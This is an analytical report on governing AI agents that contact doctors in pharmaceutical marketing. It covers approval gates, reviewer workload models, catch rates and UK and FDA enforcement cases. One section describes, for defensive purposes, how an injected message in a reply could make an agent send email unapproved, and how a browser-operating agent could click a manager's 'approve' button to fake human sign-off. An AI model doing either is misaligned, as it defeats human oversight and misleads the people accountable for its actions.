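Artefact, a consultancy that helps companies adopt AI, promotes the opposite arrangement. Its e-book describes an agent that finds groups of doctors who rarely respond and changes how often or through which channel the company contacts them "without human intervention". In another example, an agent launches an email campaign through Veeva's CRM and refines the audience and timing based on the responses. Artefact says that agents can update such plans in hours, while doing so by hand often takes weeks. PwC's *The future of CRM in pharma and life sciences* proposes giving agents the routine and time-sensitive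 parts of contact with physicians and leaving matters of judgment to people. Both firms earn money from the reorganisation this requires.

Scale is a serious argument for letting the agent act without asking. No team can read thousands of individual sequences that change every day, and even IMDA, which wants people to remain accountable, accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale. Speed is a less convincing argument, because cardiologists lose nothing if news of a once-daily dose reaches them on Thursday instead of Tuesday. An urgent safety warning does need to go out at once, which is a reason for the company to approve the text and recipients in advance and then let the agent send it.

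Artefact's e-book gives agents more freedom in its examples than in its recommendations. It describes a human in the loop as "a necessity" and calls for approval before an agent takes a critical action, especially one that involves doctors' data. Changing the channel might not count as critical, but it is hard to argue that launching an email campaign to doctors does not.

One of the e-book's reasons for this caution is legal. It quotes Florent Hassen, who leads commercial data science and AI at a company in the field, as saying that Article 22 of the GDPR requires explicit consent for automated decisions about individuals, so agents can reach fewer contacts than people can. Ordinary targeting probably falls outside Article 22, as explained earlier. But a company that shares Hassen's reading has an incentive to have a person click "approve" just so that it can reach more contacts, and that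 approval is a weak defence after the SCHUFA ruling.

In January 2026 PharmaForceIQ, which sells software that coordinates digital campaigns, bought Aktana, bringing the two positions into one company (Aktana, 2026). Choy, now head of product at PharmaForceIQ, has since described in pharmaphorum a "human-in-the-loop" platform that sends material within hours of a doctor seeing an eligible patient and can adapt the next steps immediately. In the article, Choy promises users clear reasons for each recommended action but does not say when the platform waits for their approval.

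Choy's example is a drug for the few patients with a particular mutation. If an email arrives a few hours after such a patient's appointment, the doctor may easily be able to tell whom it is about. The company also needs a source for the signal that triggers the email, and the QOL case shows how much can be wrong with a source. This is the fastest kind of contact, and it needs the most careful approval beforehand.

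Users can also move from approving each action (in the loop) to watching and stepping in when needed (on the loop) without anyone deciding that they should. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study by Anthropic of its coding agent Claude Code, found that experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. This may be sensible in programming, where people can test code and restore an earlier version, but a campaign manager cannot undo an email that 1,200 cardiologists have read. Approvers should therefore not be able to choose for themselves whether to approve each action or only watch.

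### Putting the gate in the sending system

A company can instruct its agent to always ask before sending an email, and the agent usually will. But that instruction is only one part of the text the language model processes, and a long task, a badly worded request or a hostile message in a doctor's reply can lead the agent to send an email without asking. IMDA warns that controls of this kind can be bypassed or "forgotten" and prefers system-level controls, which block the action whatever the agent decides.

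For the dosing email, the agent would have its own account in the email tool, which would let it create drafts and propose recipients but not send. When the manager approves a batch, the approval system stores the manager's name, the fingerprint of each certified version, the list version and an expiry date. The email tool compares the waiting batch with this record and sends it only if everything matches. If the approval system is down or the manager is on holiday, nothing goes out. IMDA also recommends blocking new kinds of action by default when no approval policy covers them.

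Standing rules work the same way, except that the tool checks each email against the limits as it is sent. The tool has to keep the count of emails per doctor, because an agent that loses track of its earlier messages could restart the count from zero.

The gate must also stop agents from bypassing it. Some agents operate a computer by clicking and typing in a browser, as a person would. If such an agent works in a window where the manager is logged in, it can press the manager's "approve" button, and the system will record a human approval. Approvers should therefore work from accounts that no agent can use and confirm large batches on a separate device.

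One drug company, MSD (known as Merck in the United States and Canada), has described building such controls. According to IMDA, it sorts its agents into five levels of its own and reviews the higher ones more strictly. It is adding software that enforces its policies while agents run, and will not enable the higher levels until this is in place. By default, agents built into a supplier's product may act only within that product. MSD describes uses in clinical trials and documentation, but this restriction would be just as useful in promotion, where it would prevent a CRM agent from placing an advertisement on a publisher's site.

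No permission can tell whether the manager read the list. It guarantees only that someone with the right to refuse had the chance.

### When a change reopens approval

Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. An outside body would issue them after testing the agent, and a change to its model, tools or environment could invalidate them. No such scheme binds drug companies, but they can apply the same principle when they approve agents themselves.

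Whether an approval still holds after a change of model depends on what the person approved. Approvals of a certified email or a fixed list of 1,200 names stand, because the new model changes neither. Approval of rules is less likely to hold, because the manager accepted them knowing how the old model behaved within them, and the new one may favour different doctors or send one version far more often. The same applies to approval by exception if the model picks the exceptions, since the new model may stop flagging cases that the old one flagged.

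The company can run the new model on last month's decisions without letting it send anything. If the model chooses a different version or a different week for 180 of the 1,200 cardiologists, the reviewer reads those 180 cases and looks for a cause. The company can then renew the rules, tighten them or return to batch approval for a few weeks. To do this, the company needs advance notice from the supplier, and preferably the right to keep using the old model in the meantime.

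A new tool should require new approval, as a new country or data source does. An agent with rules for email has no approved limits for text messages, even if the same supplier offers both in one product. A full review every morning would be impractical for a model that retrains every night. The company could instead set a threshold, such as a change in more than 5% of the model's choices within a week, and suspend the agent's standing permission when the model crosses it.

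IMDA suggests a full governance review for model updates and a lighter one for minor changes such as refined prompts. This underestimates the effect of prompts in promotion, where adding one line, such as "give priority to doctors who have not yet prescribed the tablet", may change every recipient. The company should judge a change by how many of the agent's decisions it alters, which it can measure with the same replay of last month's cases.

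## Calculating the reviewers' workload

A company that makes its AI agent wait for approval before sending each email needs enough reviewers to keep up. If it has too few, the emails pile up or the reviewers rush. Most published figures on this work come from firms that sell review software, and some are older than they look.

### How long approval takes

Promotional material took an average of 21 days to get from creation to approval, according to Veeva (2022), which used data from 350 companies for September 2020 to December 2021. The material was "in review" for about 15 of those days.

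The 15 days include more than reading time. Veeva's *Digital Content More Than Doubles Promotional Response* counts from when a company first sends a document to MLR review until final approval, so the figure includes the days an agency spends correcting the draft. William McCully, co-founder of Aithena, which develops AI for MLR review, said in a talk summarised by Reuters Events that the time is split about equally between review and re-editing. His co-founder, Hank Du, added that much of the delay comes from material waiting while reviewers read references or talk to the brand team.

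Aithena, a vendor, reports that AI cut total review time by 90% in its pilots, or about 75 hours per item. Du attributes the saving to removing idle time, so it would be a serious mistake for a company to dismiss 90% of its reviewers because of this figure. To calculate their workload, the company has to measure the time they spend working.

Other published averages are longer. EY, which sells a review tool, gives 24 days without a date or source, and Salesforce's *From Static Content to Living Compliance* gives 50 to 60 days for a review cycle. The firms may be counting from different starting points. Review times also vary a lot around the average. Veeva's figure for time in review rose from 13.5 days in November 2022 to 17 at the end of that year, and to nearly 25 in the United States. Veeva linked the increase to the holidays.

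### How much material there is

Veeva reports strong growth in promotional material, but the FDA's count of the pieces that companies submit with Form 2253 grew very little over the same years.

| Year | Growth according to Veeva | Pieces submitted to the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% worldwide | Over 145,000 (up 7.5%) |
| 2022 | 20% worldwide | Over 140,000 (down 5.5%) |
| 2023 | 7% worldwide, 29% in the US | Over 139,000 (down 0.4%) |
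| 2024 | No figure | Over 150,000 (up 7.9%) |

The 29% figure compares 2023 with 2022, although Veeva (2025) published it in May 2025. The FDA's newsletter, *The Brief Summary* (2024), recorded a slight fall for 2023. *The Brief Summary* (2025) recorded a rise for 2024, but the total was still only a little higher than the FDA's total for 2021.

Both sets of figures could be right. Veeva counts what its customers produce in its system, including training material that never goes to the FDA. It also noted in 2022 that customers were using the system for more of their work, so some of the growth may be material that companies previously handled elsewhere. A company planning its staffing should count its own submissions rather than apply the 29% figure.

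Much of what reviewers approve gets little use. Veeva reports that field teams rarely or never use 77% of approved content. This figure comes from data for the last quarter of 2022, though Veeva was still repeating it in 2025. Veeva (2025) also gives "nearly 80%", citing a report on the last quarter of 2023. The figure covers material for representatives and their colleagues, so it may not apply to websites, but it suggests that some companies could reduce the workload by producing less. An AI agent could also change the figure, since it can search the whole library and may select a leaflet that nobody has opened for a year.

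Less evidence supports the forecasts. McCully told a 2026 conference that the industry expects to produce three times as much content, according to Reuters Events (2026), but the summary gives no source or date for this. The 70% cut in manual MLR labour is a target that Veeva announced when it bought the company behind Falcon MLR, and Veeva (2026) called it a "potential". If both forecasts came true, and the 70% applied to each item, reviewers would still have 90% of the work they have now, because 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. Basu cited a projection that AI will drive 38% of MLR by 2028. It comes from a survey of 101 people at ten companies, only 52 of whom answered that question, according to Veeva's *AI in MLR* (2026).

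### Reviewing 15,000 decisions a week

These figures don't include the decisions an agent makes after reviewers have approved the material. Suppose the company that sells Tamrivex lets an agent choose three contacts a week for each of 5,000 neurologists in the United States. A contact can be an email, an advertisement on a medical website or a visit that the agent suggests to a representative. The agent uses only approved messages, but it makes 15,000 decisions a week about which message to send to which neurologist, how and when.

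If a reviewer spends one minute on each decision, approving them all takes 250 hours. At 35 hours a week, that is the work of about seven full-time reviewers, each judging 420 contacts a day and doing nothing else. The company would need more reviewers to cover holidays and illness.

The company could instead combine three of the looser forms of approval. It would divide the neurologists into 40 segments, such as hospital neurologists who have never prescribed Tamrivex, and a reviewer would approve the rule for each. Software would flag 300 unusual contacts for a person to review before they happen. Reviewers would also check a random sample of 300 contacts afterwards.

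| Work | Items a week | Minutes each | Hours a week | Errors likely to get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every contact | 15,000 | 1 | 250 | Errors that take more than a minute to find; patterns across many contacts |
| Approve the rule for each segment | 40 | 20 | 13.3 | Wrong data about individual doctors |
| Review exceptions | 300 | 5 | 25 | Anything the software does not flag |
| Check a sample afterwards | 300 | 3 | 15 | All of that week's errors, since the contacts have already happened |

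The last three rows add up to about 53 hours, or the work of one and a half reviewers. If the reviewers read only the rules that have changed, the total falls further, to about 43 hours in a week with ten changed rules.

A reviewer with one minute per contact can notice that a doctor on the list is a psychiatrist, but does not have time to look up a hospital and discover that it treats only children. Having reviewers approve every contact therefore still lets that mistake through. A reviewer with five minutes for a flagged contact can look up the hospital.

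Approving rules carries a different risk. An average segment has 125 doctors and gets 375 contacts a week. If a reviewer approves a rule that sends the wrong message to that segment, all 375 contacts that week will be wrong.

### How many errors get through

A simple formula gives the expected number of errors that reach doctors when reviewers look at every decision:

errors released = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

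Here *N* is the number of decisions, *e* is the share that are wrong and *c* is the catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers find. If 1% of the agent's 15,000 decisions are wrong and the reviewers catch 70% of the errors (an assumption at this point), then 15,000 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 45 errors get through every week, despite 250 hours of review.

Halving the agent's error rate would bring this down to between 22 and 23. Raising the catch rate from 70% to 85% would do the same, but may be much harder. The company can also reduce *N*. With one contact a week instead of three, reviewers would take 83 hours to approve everything and would let through 15 errors. Neurologists might also prefer fewer contacts. In the Merck case, the PMCPA objected to an average of one promotional email every four days.

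When people review only the exceptions, the formula needs another term, *f*, for the share of errors that the software flags:

errors released = *N* × *e* × (1 − *f* × *c*)

If the software flags 60% of the errors and reviewers catch 70% of those, 87 errors get through. Even if reviewers caught every flagged error, the 60 unflagged ones would get through. Spending five minutes on each case may improve the reviewers' catch rate, but even if they caught 90% of flagged errors, the software would have to flag 78% of all errors to match the 45 released under full review.

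Approving the rules first can make up the difference. If it removes the causes of half the agent's errors, *e* falls to 0.5% and about 44 errors get through, almost the same number as under full review, in about a fifth of the hours. This result depends entirely on invented values for *f* and *e*. A company that wants to rely on it has to measure its own values, and *f* is harder to measure because somebody has to search for errors among the contacts the software did not flag.

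The formula also gives all errors equal weight, so sending an email on a Sunday counts the same as telling a neurologist that patients can take Tamrivex alone. It is better to calculate the dangerous errors separately. If three of the 15,000 weekly decisions are errors that could harm a patient, and reviewers catch 70% of such errors, 0.9 get through each week, or about 47 a year.

### What a sample can show

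The formula for the chance of finding a wrong name on a QOL call plan also gives the sample size of 300 contacts. If 1% of contacts are wrong, 299 is the smallest sample with a 95% chance of containing at least one error, because the chance that all 299 are correct is 0.99^299, or just under 5%.

The reviewer still has to recognise an error when the sample includes one. If one contact in 100 is wrong and the reviewer catches 70% of errors, the chance of noticing at least one error in 299 contacts is 88%, and the reviewer would need to check 427 contacts to raise it to 95%. Rarer errors need much larger samples. If one contact in 1,000 is wrong, the company needs to sample 2,995 contacts for a 95% chance of including an error, and reviewing them at three minutes each would take about 150 hours.

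If reviewers find no errors in a sample of 299 contacts, and would have recognised any that were there, the company can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. But a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 150 wrong contacts a week.

A random sample can miss a small group entirely. If 20 of the neurologists work in Wyoming, they together get 60 contacts a week, and there is about a 30% chance that a random sample of 300 includes none of those contacts. The company could draw five contacts from each of the 40 segments and the other 100 at random, but it should then not treat the whole sample as random when it estimates the error rate.

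The reviewers draw the sample after all 150 wrong contacts have happened. It contains about three of them, and the reviewers notice about two. Finding these errors is useful only if someone identifies the cause, such as a wrong specialty code from a data supplier, and corrects it before the next contacts go out. Checking 60 contacts a day takes as long in total as checking 300 on Friday, but it gives a 45% chance that the first day's sample contains an error.

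### How versions multiply

So far the agent has chosen among finished messages. If it assembles emails from approved parts, the number of possible emails grows much faster than the number of parts. A Tamrivex email might have five slots: a subject line, a headline, a claim, a picture and a closing line. With four variants for each slot, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 possible emails, and a sixth slot with four variants would raise the total to 4,096.

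At ten minutes each, reading all 1,024 versions of the email would take about 171 hours, while reading its 20 parts separately would take less than three and a half hours. This is partly why Veeva recommends building material from approved parts. About 150 emails like this would have as many versions in total as the number of promotional pieces companies submitted to the FDA in 2024.

Reviewers who read the parts separately miss errors that arise when the agent combines them. A reviewer may approve the headline "Get back to your life" and, separately, a photograph of a woman driving. Together they suggest that patients on Tamrivex can drive, which may be untrue and dangerous.

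Reviewers can check every pair of parts without reading every email. There are 160 possible pairs, and each email contains ten of them. A well-chosen set of 16 emails includes every pair exactly once and takes two hours and 40 minutes to read. An error that arises only when three particular parts appear together can still get through, so it makes sense to forbid combinations that look risky and to keep sampling the emails the agent sends.

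Reviewers have no such shortcut when an agent writes freely. If one of the three weekly contacts is a newly written email, they have 5,000 new texts to read every week. At ten minutes each, that takes 833 hours, the work of about 24 full-time reviewers.

### Why the queue grows

If a company calculates that it needs 35 hours of review a week, hiring one person for 35 hours would work badly, because cases do not arrive evenly. On a quiet morning the reviewer has nothing to do and cannot save that time for a busy afternoon.

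The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer who takes cases in the order they arrive. They arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. If the reviewer is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average wait before a review begins is

wait = review time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

| Share of time busy | Average wait | With five-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × the review time | 5 minutes |
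| 80% | 4 × | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 9 × | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 19 × | 95 minutes |
| 99% | 99 × | Over 8 hours |

The 300 exceptions in the Tamrivex example take 25 of one reviewer's 35 hours, so the reviewer is busy 71% of the time and the average wait is about 12 minutes. If a change to the agent raises the number of exceptions by a third, to 400, the reviewer is busy 95% of the time and the average wait is eight times as long, at 100 minutes.

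Agents can make this worse by working in bursts. If the agent plans the whole week overnight and delivers all 300 exceptions on Monday morning, one reviewer will not finish until Thursday. The formula does not cover this case because it assumes random arrivals. Having the agent plan one day at a time would help.

Items that come back for another review also take up reviewers' time. In Veeva's data from 2020 and 2021, the average item went through 1.4 review cycles, so ten new items meant 14 reviews. At that rate, if first reviews fill 60% of a reviewer's time and repeat reviews take as long as first ones, all reviews together fill 84%, and the average wait rises from 1.5 times the review time to just over five times. AI pre-checks could prevent some of these repeat reviews. In Veeva's survey, 82% of those who answered said they commonly spent time correcting unsupported claims or missing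 references, and 42% mentioned spelling, grammar or punctuation.

Veeva states that rising volume has not affected MLR review times, though the same account describes reviewer numbers as stagnant or falling. On this model, approval should have slowed. The explanation may be harmless, if reviewers had time to spare or more of the material reuses text they already know. But reviewers may also be spending less time on each item, in which case the catch rate would fall while the average number of days stayed the same. A company can find out which explanation is right by timing reviews of similar material each year.

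## Do reviewers of promotional material catch errors?

The workload calculation used a catch rate of 70%. Human reviewers also averaged 70% in a comparison that Aithena presented at a conference in 2026. This seems to be the only published measurement of how well people review promotional material. Aithena sells AI for this work, and the AI in the comparison did much better than the people.

### The Aithena comparison

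| | Average catch rate | Worst catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 70% | 37% |
| AI | About 95% | 91% |

Hank Du, one of Aithena's founders, said that people were more precise (a larger share of the errors they flagged were real) because they understand the context of an error. Du gave no figures.

The numbers come from Reuters Events, which used generative AI to summarise the transcript of the talk. The study does not appear to be public. The summary describes it as controlled but omits how many reviewers and documents it involved, how it defined an error, and who decided what the errors were.

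The result could depend on the kinds of error in the test. If half were wrong logos and missing reference numbers, software would find nearly all of those, and a pharmacist who ignored them to concentrate on a misleading graph would look careless. If Aithena planted the errors, it may have chosen the kinds its system looks for. The result also depends on whether the reviewers had ten minutes or an afternoon for each document.

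The 37% is harder to interpret than the average. Du said that on such days errors "get slipped through the net", and the summary attributes this to the limits of human attention under a heavy workload. But the worst result in any series of tests is partly bad luck. Suppose each document contained eight errors and reviewers always had a 70% chance of spotting each one. In 20 reviews, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one reviewer found three errors or fewer, a catch rate below 38%. With 20 errors in each document, the chance of a result as bad as 37% would be below 3%, so such a result would probably mean that reviewers did perform worse on some days. Without knowing the size of the tests, nobody outside Aithena can tell whether the 37% reflects worse performance or chance.

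A company can use 70% as a rough planning figure if it also calculates the result for a lower one. In the earlier example, reviewers who checked all 15,000 of the agent's weekly decisions let 45 errors through at a 70% catch rate. At 37%, they would let through about 95. Even this estimate goes beyond the evidence, because Aithena tested people reading promotional material, not people judging which neurologist should get an email.

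### The claim that review should have caught 75% of UK cases

In the same talk, Aithena's other founder, William McCully, said that "nearly 75%" of recent UK enforcement cases concerned problems that MLR review should have caught. McCully listed wrong or missing mandatory information, misleading or unsubstantiated claims, and out-of-date prescribing information. The pair put the share at two-thirds in their earlier talk, which Reuters Events' *Break the approval bottleneck with AI accelerated content activation* summarises. Neither summary identifies the cases or the period, so readers cannot repeat the count.

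Even an accurate count would not give a catch rate. Suppose reviewers receive 10,000 drafts containing errors and stop 9,900. Doctors complain about some of the other 100, and McCully could truthfully say that review should have caught them. McCully could truthfully say the same if reviewers had stopped only 1,000. The AI-written summary nevertheless calls the 37% catch rate "the mechanism producing the 75% figure", but neither number is evidence for that.

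The founders also seem to disagree about which errors are the problem. In the earlier talk, Du said that people without much compliance training can spot a missing job code or missing prescribing information, and that these are not the issues that cause problems in review. But McCully's list starts with mandatory information. This matters to software buyers because a program can check whether prescribing information is present far more reliably than whether a comparison is fair.

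McCully's claim also assumes that a reviewer saw the material. In several recent cases, nobody had sent it for review.

### Twelve cases under Clause 8.1

The twelve recent cases that the PMCPA lists under Clause 8.1, the UK certification rule, fall into three groups. In some, a signatory certified the material and the PMCPA Panel later ruled against its content, which means the signatory missed something. In others, the material was never certified. In the rest, the Panel found no breach of the clause.

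A breach of Clause 8.1 means that the final form lacked a proper certificate, so a list of such breaches will naturally contain many cases in which no reviewer saw the error. Cipla's case is an example. It hired an agency to tell NHS bodies about a rebate on an inhaler called Bibecfo. Cipla regarded the rebate as a financial arrangement outside the Code, so it did not have the agency's email certified. According to the PMCPA's *CASE/0665/07/25 and CASE/0683/08/25* (2026), the agency normally used standard templates, but in July 2025 an employee added that switching to Bibecfo meant "no compromise on clinical efficacy". The email also had no prescribing information and no statement on reporting side effects. The case would fit McCully's 75%, although no reviewer had a chance to catch these errors. An AI agent that tries to improve a template could cause the same breach.

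AstraZeneca's reviewers did not see the promotion in advance either. In June 2025 an independent organisation announced on LinkedIn that the cancer drug Lynparza had won its award for "Best Pharmaceutical Product". Eighteen of the company's UK employees, including two vice-presidents, interacted with the post and so probably spread it to their own contacts. The Panel in the PMCPA's *CASE/0732/09/25 Complainant/Chief Executive v AstraZeneca* ruled that these interactions amounted to issuing uncertified promotional material.

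The PMCPA's *CASE/0599/05/25 Complainant v Chiesi* (2026) concerned a press release from Chiesi's UK company that linked to a report on inhalers that do less damage to the climate. A medical signatory had examined both documents and approved them as non-promotional, so nobody certified them. But the report's case study covered three inhalers, all made by Chiesi, and named two of them more than 20 times each. The Panel ruled that the company had failed to certify promotional material. The certificate was missing because the signatory had judged the material non-promotional.

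Organon had a similar problem with slides for a webinar on contraceptive counselling, according to the PMCPA's *Allegations about certification of a slide deck for contraception webinars* (2026). That case came under the 2021 Code and is not one of the twelve cases. Du recalled an item that had been through several rounds of review and was nearly approved when someone asked whether it should be promotional at all. Reviewers could sensibly ask this first, because the answer determines which rules apply.

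Sanofi's case involved two different failures. Sanofi sells an antibody for babies against the respiratory virus RSV, and Pfizer sells a vaccine against it for pregnant women. Sanofi paid for an article in the *Health Service Journal* that compared results in Ireland, which uses the antibody, with those in the UK, which uses the vaccine. Pfizer objected that the UK programme had started only in August and September 2024 and gave the vaccine from the 28th week of pregnancy, so it could hardly have protected many newborns yet.

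In the PMCPA's *CASE/0689/08/25 Pfizer v Sanofi* (2026), several reviewers looked at the article, and a medical signatory approved it as non-promotional on February 7, 2025. The employee who owned the material, rather than a signatory, then approved the final form, which included a banner and other elements from the journal's website. Sanofi said that this broke its own procedure. The PMCPA found a breach of Clause 8.1, and also ruled that the article was misleading and disparaged Pfizer's vaccine. The people who reviewed the text had let those problems through before the employee approved the final form.

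The other failure comes closest, among these cases, to an error that a reviewer simply missed. A journalist at the *Sunday Express* had sent Sanofi five questions about RSV. Sanofi said that it reviewed and certified its answers before sending them, and the Panel found no breach of the certification rule for non-promotional material. Yet the Panel ruled that the resulting newspaper article was misleading. It judges a company's responsibility for such articles by the information the company supplied, so the ruling suggests a fault in the certified answers. The signatory also revised the answers after certifying and sending the first version, though Sanofi said the revision made no difference to the article. In July 2026 the PMCPA sanctioned Sanofi by publishing an advertisement that listed its breaches.

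In the PMCPA's *CASE/0702/08/25 Complainant v AGB Pharma* (2026), the Panel agreed with the company's signatory, who had separately certified a video as non-promotional. The video showed parents how to crush AGB Pharma's melatonin tablet, Adaflex, and mix it with water. A complainant argued that the video needed prescribing information because a doctor's leaflet pad included a link to it.

The published clause numbers for the other seven cases show five breaches of Clause 8.1 and two rulings of no breach, but these numbers aren't enough to tell whether a reviewer erred. For instance, the PMCPA's *CASE/1029/07/26* concerned both the black triangle and the certification of Neuraxpharm's website for the drug Briumvi. A signatory may have examined the site and overlooked a problem with the triangle, which would be a reviewer's error, or no signatory may have examined it, as in Cipla's case.

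### Reviewers' misses usually come under other clauses

Reviewers can miss errors in the material they certify. In November and December 2018, Otsuka Europe issued new versions of the prescribing information for Jinarc, a kidney medicine. Both omitted details on severe kidney disease, abdominal pain and acute liver failure that an earlier revision had added. Otsuka certified both versions and distributed them to its affiliates, though it said that neither appeared in external material, according to the PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/3151/1/19 Anonymous Employees v Otsuka Europe*. Software could have found the omissions in a second by comparing the new versions with the earlier one.

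The PMCPA's *Alleged omissions from the prescribing information for Adaflex* (2026) reports a similar omission. After a complaint that a version dated November 2023 left out warnings about fertility, the Panel found breaches of the clauses on misleading information and prescribing information. AGB's leaflet pad, dated December 2023, also carried prescribing information. If this was the November version, the signatory who was right about the video missed the omission on the pad's back cover.

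In another complaint by Pfizer against Sanofi, the PMCPA (2026) found that Sanofi had given a relative risk without the absolute risk, a mistake a trained reviewer should know to look for. Again, there was no breach of the certification rule for non-promotional material.

Some errors arise only after a reviewer has correctly approved the material. The PMCPA's *CASE/0639/06/25 Complainant v Chiesi* (2026) concerned a web page for the inhaler Fostair that relied on an out-of-date asthma guideline. If the guideline changed after certification, the signatory's decision was correct at the time and the fault was leaving the page online. Anyone counting the errors reviewers miss would therefore have to compare the date each item was certified with the date it became wrong.

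### Why complaints cannot give an error rate

Nine breaches in twelve cases is a proportion of the complaints and admissions on one list. An error rate would be the number of faulty pieces, including those nobody reported, divided by the number that companies issued. Pfizer and Lupin had a commercial reason to read their competitors' material closely, but a busy doctor who gets a misleading email is more likely to delete it than to report it.

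The Panel also rules only on clauses that someone has raised. In the AstraZeneca case, it noted that nobody had cited Clause 11.2, on promotion outside a medicine's approved uses, and made no ruling on it. A published case can therefore contain errors that do not appear in any count.

One case provides enough data to calculate an error rate. Otsuka Europe told the PMCPA that it had 64 job bags, the approval files for individual pieces of material, for a single medical congress. The PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/3153/1/19 Anonymous v Otsuka Europe* reports that 62 of them (97%) had at least one error, such as a missing or incorrect certificate. This rate measures faults in the approval process at one company that was already under investigation, and a leaflet with a faulty certificate may still be accurate.

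AstraZeneca's case allows an estimate of how many employees went unnoticed. After the LinkedIn post, the company checked 255 interactions and identified ten UK employees. The complainant's screenshots showed 14, of whom AstraZeneca had found only six. Seven of the eight it had missed did not show "AstraZeneca" in their job titles, and one used a different surname. If the two searches were independent, AstraZeneca found about 43% of the employees, which puts the true total at about 23. The two searches together found 18, so both may have missed about five people, or more if they tended to miss the same ones. A company could estimate how many errors its reviewers miss in the same way, by having two of them read the same material separately.

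### What the FDA's letters show

The FDA's letters about drug promotion are a weak measure of how well reviewers catch errors, for the same reason. The number of letters rose steeply from September 2025, when the FDA was checking promotion more closely, partly with AI. Reviewers are unlikely to have become so much worse within a few months.

The FDA sent manufacturers 74 letters in 2025, about one for every 2,000 pieces that companies submitted in 2024. Manufacturers could have made errors far more often than that, so the ratio is not a useful estimate of their error rate.

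OPDP, the FDA's office for prescription drug promotion, issued its first notice of violation of 2025 over an exhibition stand panel promoting a drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The panel made claims about how well the drug worked but gave no information about its risks, and it lacked data to support its comparisons. The FDA learned of the panel from the company's own Form 2253 submission and from a complaint, according to *Haven’t Got Time for the Panel*, a bulletin from the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory.

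The MLR reviewers may have overlooked the missing risks, but they may also have seen the panel beside another one that listed them, or objected and been overruled. The designer could have changed the panel after they approved it. The same explanations are possible when a letter is about an email to doctors. To learn which one applies, the company has to look at the version its reviewers saw and at their comments, and the FDA does not normally publish either.

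### The missing research

There appears to be no independent study of how many errors MLR reviewers catch, how often two reviewers agree, or whether AI helps them. The Veeva (2025) survey that ranked unsupported claims first covers only errors that somebody noticed, so it cannot show what reviewers overlook.

A catch rate depends on who decides what counts as an error, so agreement between reviewers is worth studying separately. The UK cases suggest that experienced people disagree considerably. Cipla accepted that its email was promotional but defended "no compromise on clinical efficacy" as accurate, since the regulator had approved Bibecfo as equivalent to an existing inhaler. The Panel ruled that the email contained an unsubstantiated claim. AstraZeneca argued that "best" was merely part of the award's name, but the Panel treated it as a superlative about the drug. Chiesi re-examined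 its report after the complaint and still considered it non-promotional.

A reviewer who approved Chiesi's report would score full marks on a test if the company's own experts decided the correct answers, but would fail if the test used the Panel's rulings. This is a particular problem for Aithena's figures, because the AI's 95% would mean little if the people who set the correct answers shared its designers' view of the rules. A company also gains less from a second review by close colleagues, who may repeat the first reviewer's mistake for the same reasons.

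### What it costs when AI flags too much

Precision is the share of flagged items that are real errors. An AI can raise its catch rate by flagging anything remotely doubtful, but people then have to check every flag.

Du said that some material in Aithena's pilots contained more than 100 or even 200 separate claims. Suppose a company has 50 such documents for Tamrivex, with 200 claims each, and 100 of the 10,000 claims are wrong. The reviewer finds 70 of the errors and wrongly flags ten correct claims. The AI finds 95 errors but wrongly flags 3% of the 9,900 correct claims. The company could instead use a stricter setting, which makes the AI flag fewer claims. The AI then finds 85 errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct claims. Checking a flag takes two minutes. All the numbers in this example are invented except the two average catch rates.

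| Who flags | Errors found | False flags | Precision | Time to check all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 70 | 10 | 88% | 2.7 hours |
| AI, sensitive setting | 95 | 297 | 24% | 13.1 hours |
| AI, stricter setting | 85 | 99 | 46% | 6.1 hours |

On the sensitive setting, the AI finds 25 more errors than the reviewer, and its flags take about ten more hours to check, or roughly 25 minutes for each extra error. That time is well spent if the error is a missing warning about liver damage, but not if it is a misplaced comma. A company should therefore choose the setting separately for each kind of error, accepting many false flags on safety information and very few on punctuation.

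Precision also falls as the material improves. Suppose writers correct most mistakes before review, so that only 20 of the 10,000 claims are wrong. On the sensitive setting, the AI finds 19 of them and wrongly flags about 299 correct claims. Its catch rate is still 95%, but its precision drops to 6%, and the reviewer has to dismiss nearly 16 false flags for every real error the AI finds. A vendor that tests its system on documents full of planted errors will therefore report much higher precision than a company sees on its own near-final drafts.

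Aithena estimates that AI support cuts the time spent on technical review, which includes checking claims against their references, by 61%. A buyer should ask whether this figure accounts for the time people spend dismissing false flags, and how many flags the AI raised.

Du said that the best reviews come from people using AI, but the summary includes no catch rate for the combination. That rate would depend on how the person and the AI work together. If a reviewer with a 70% catch rate reads the whole document, and the AI independently finds 95% of errors, together they find 98.5%, provided the reviewer accepts every correct flag. In practice they would probably find fewer, because both are likely to miss subtle errors.

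A reviewer who reads only the flagged claims cannot catch more errors than the AI, and may catch fewer. On the sensitive setting, three flags in four are false, so the reviewer gets used to dismissing flags. If the reviewer dismisses 30% of the correct ones, the two together catch 66.5% of errors, which is less than the reviewer caught alone.

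## Do people who approve AI recommendations catch the bad ones?

People who approve a suggested visit or a list of recipients often see only what the AI chose and its reason for choosing it, whereas a reviewer of promotional material can read the whole document. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often these approvers catch bad recommendations in the promotion of medicines. The nearest evidence comes from other salespeople, doctors, programmers and insurance reviewers, some of whom refused good advice while others accepted bad advice.

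### Representatives who follow or ignore suggestions

Vendors mostly measure how often representatives follow the software's recommendations. InstaLILY's *Why do pharma reps ignore CRM targeting lists, and what changes that?* says adoption of CRM targeting is usually 20% to 30%. It reports that adoption of InstaLILY's own agent, which explains every call it recommends, exceeded 90% within six months at one maker of plasma-derived therapies.

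Higher adoption is an improvement only if the recommendations are good. If 50 of 1,000 suggested visits are wrong and representatives can't tell which, they will make about 12 wrong visits by following a quarter of the suggestions and 45 by following 90%.

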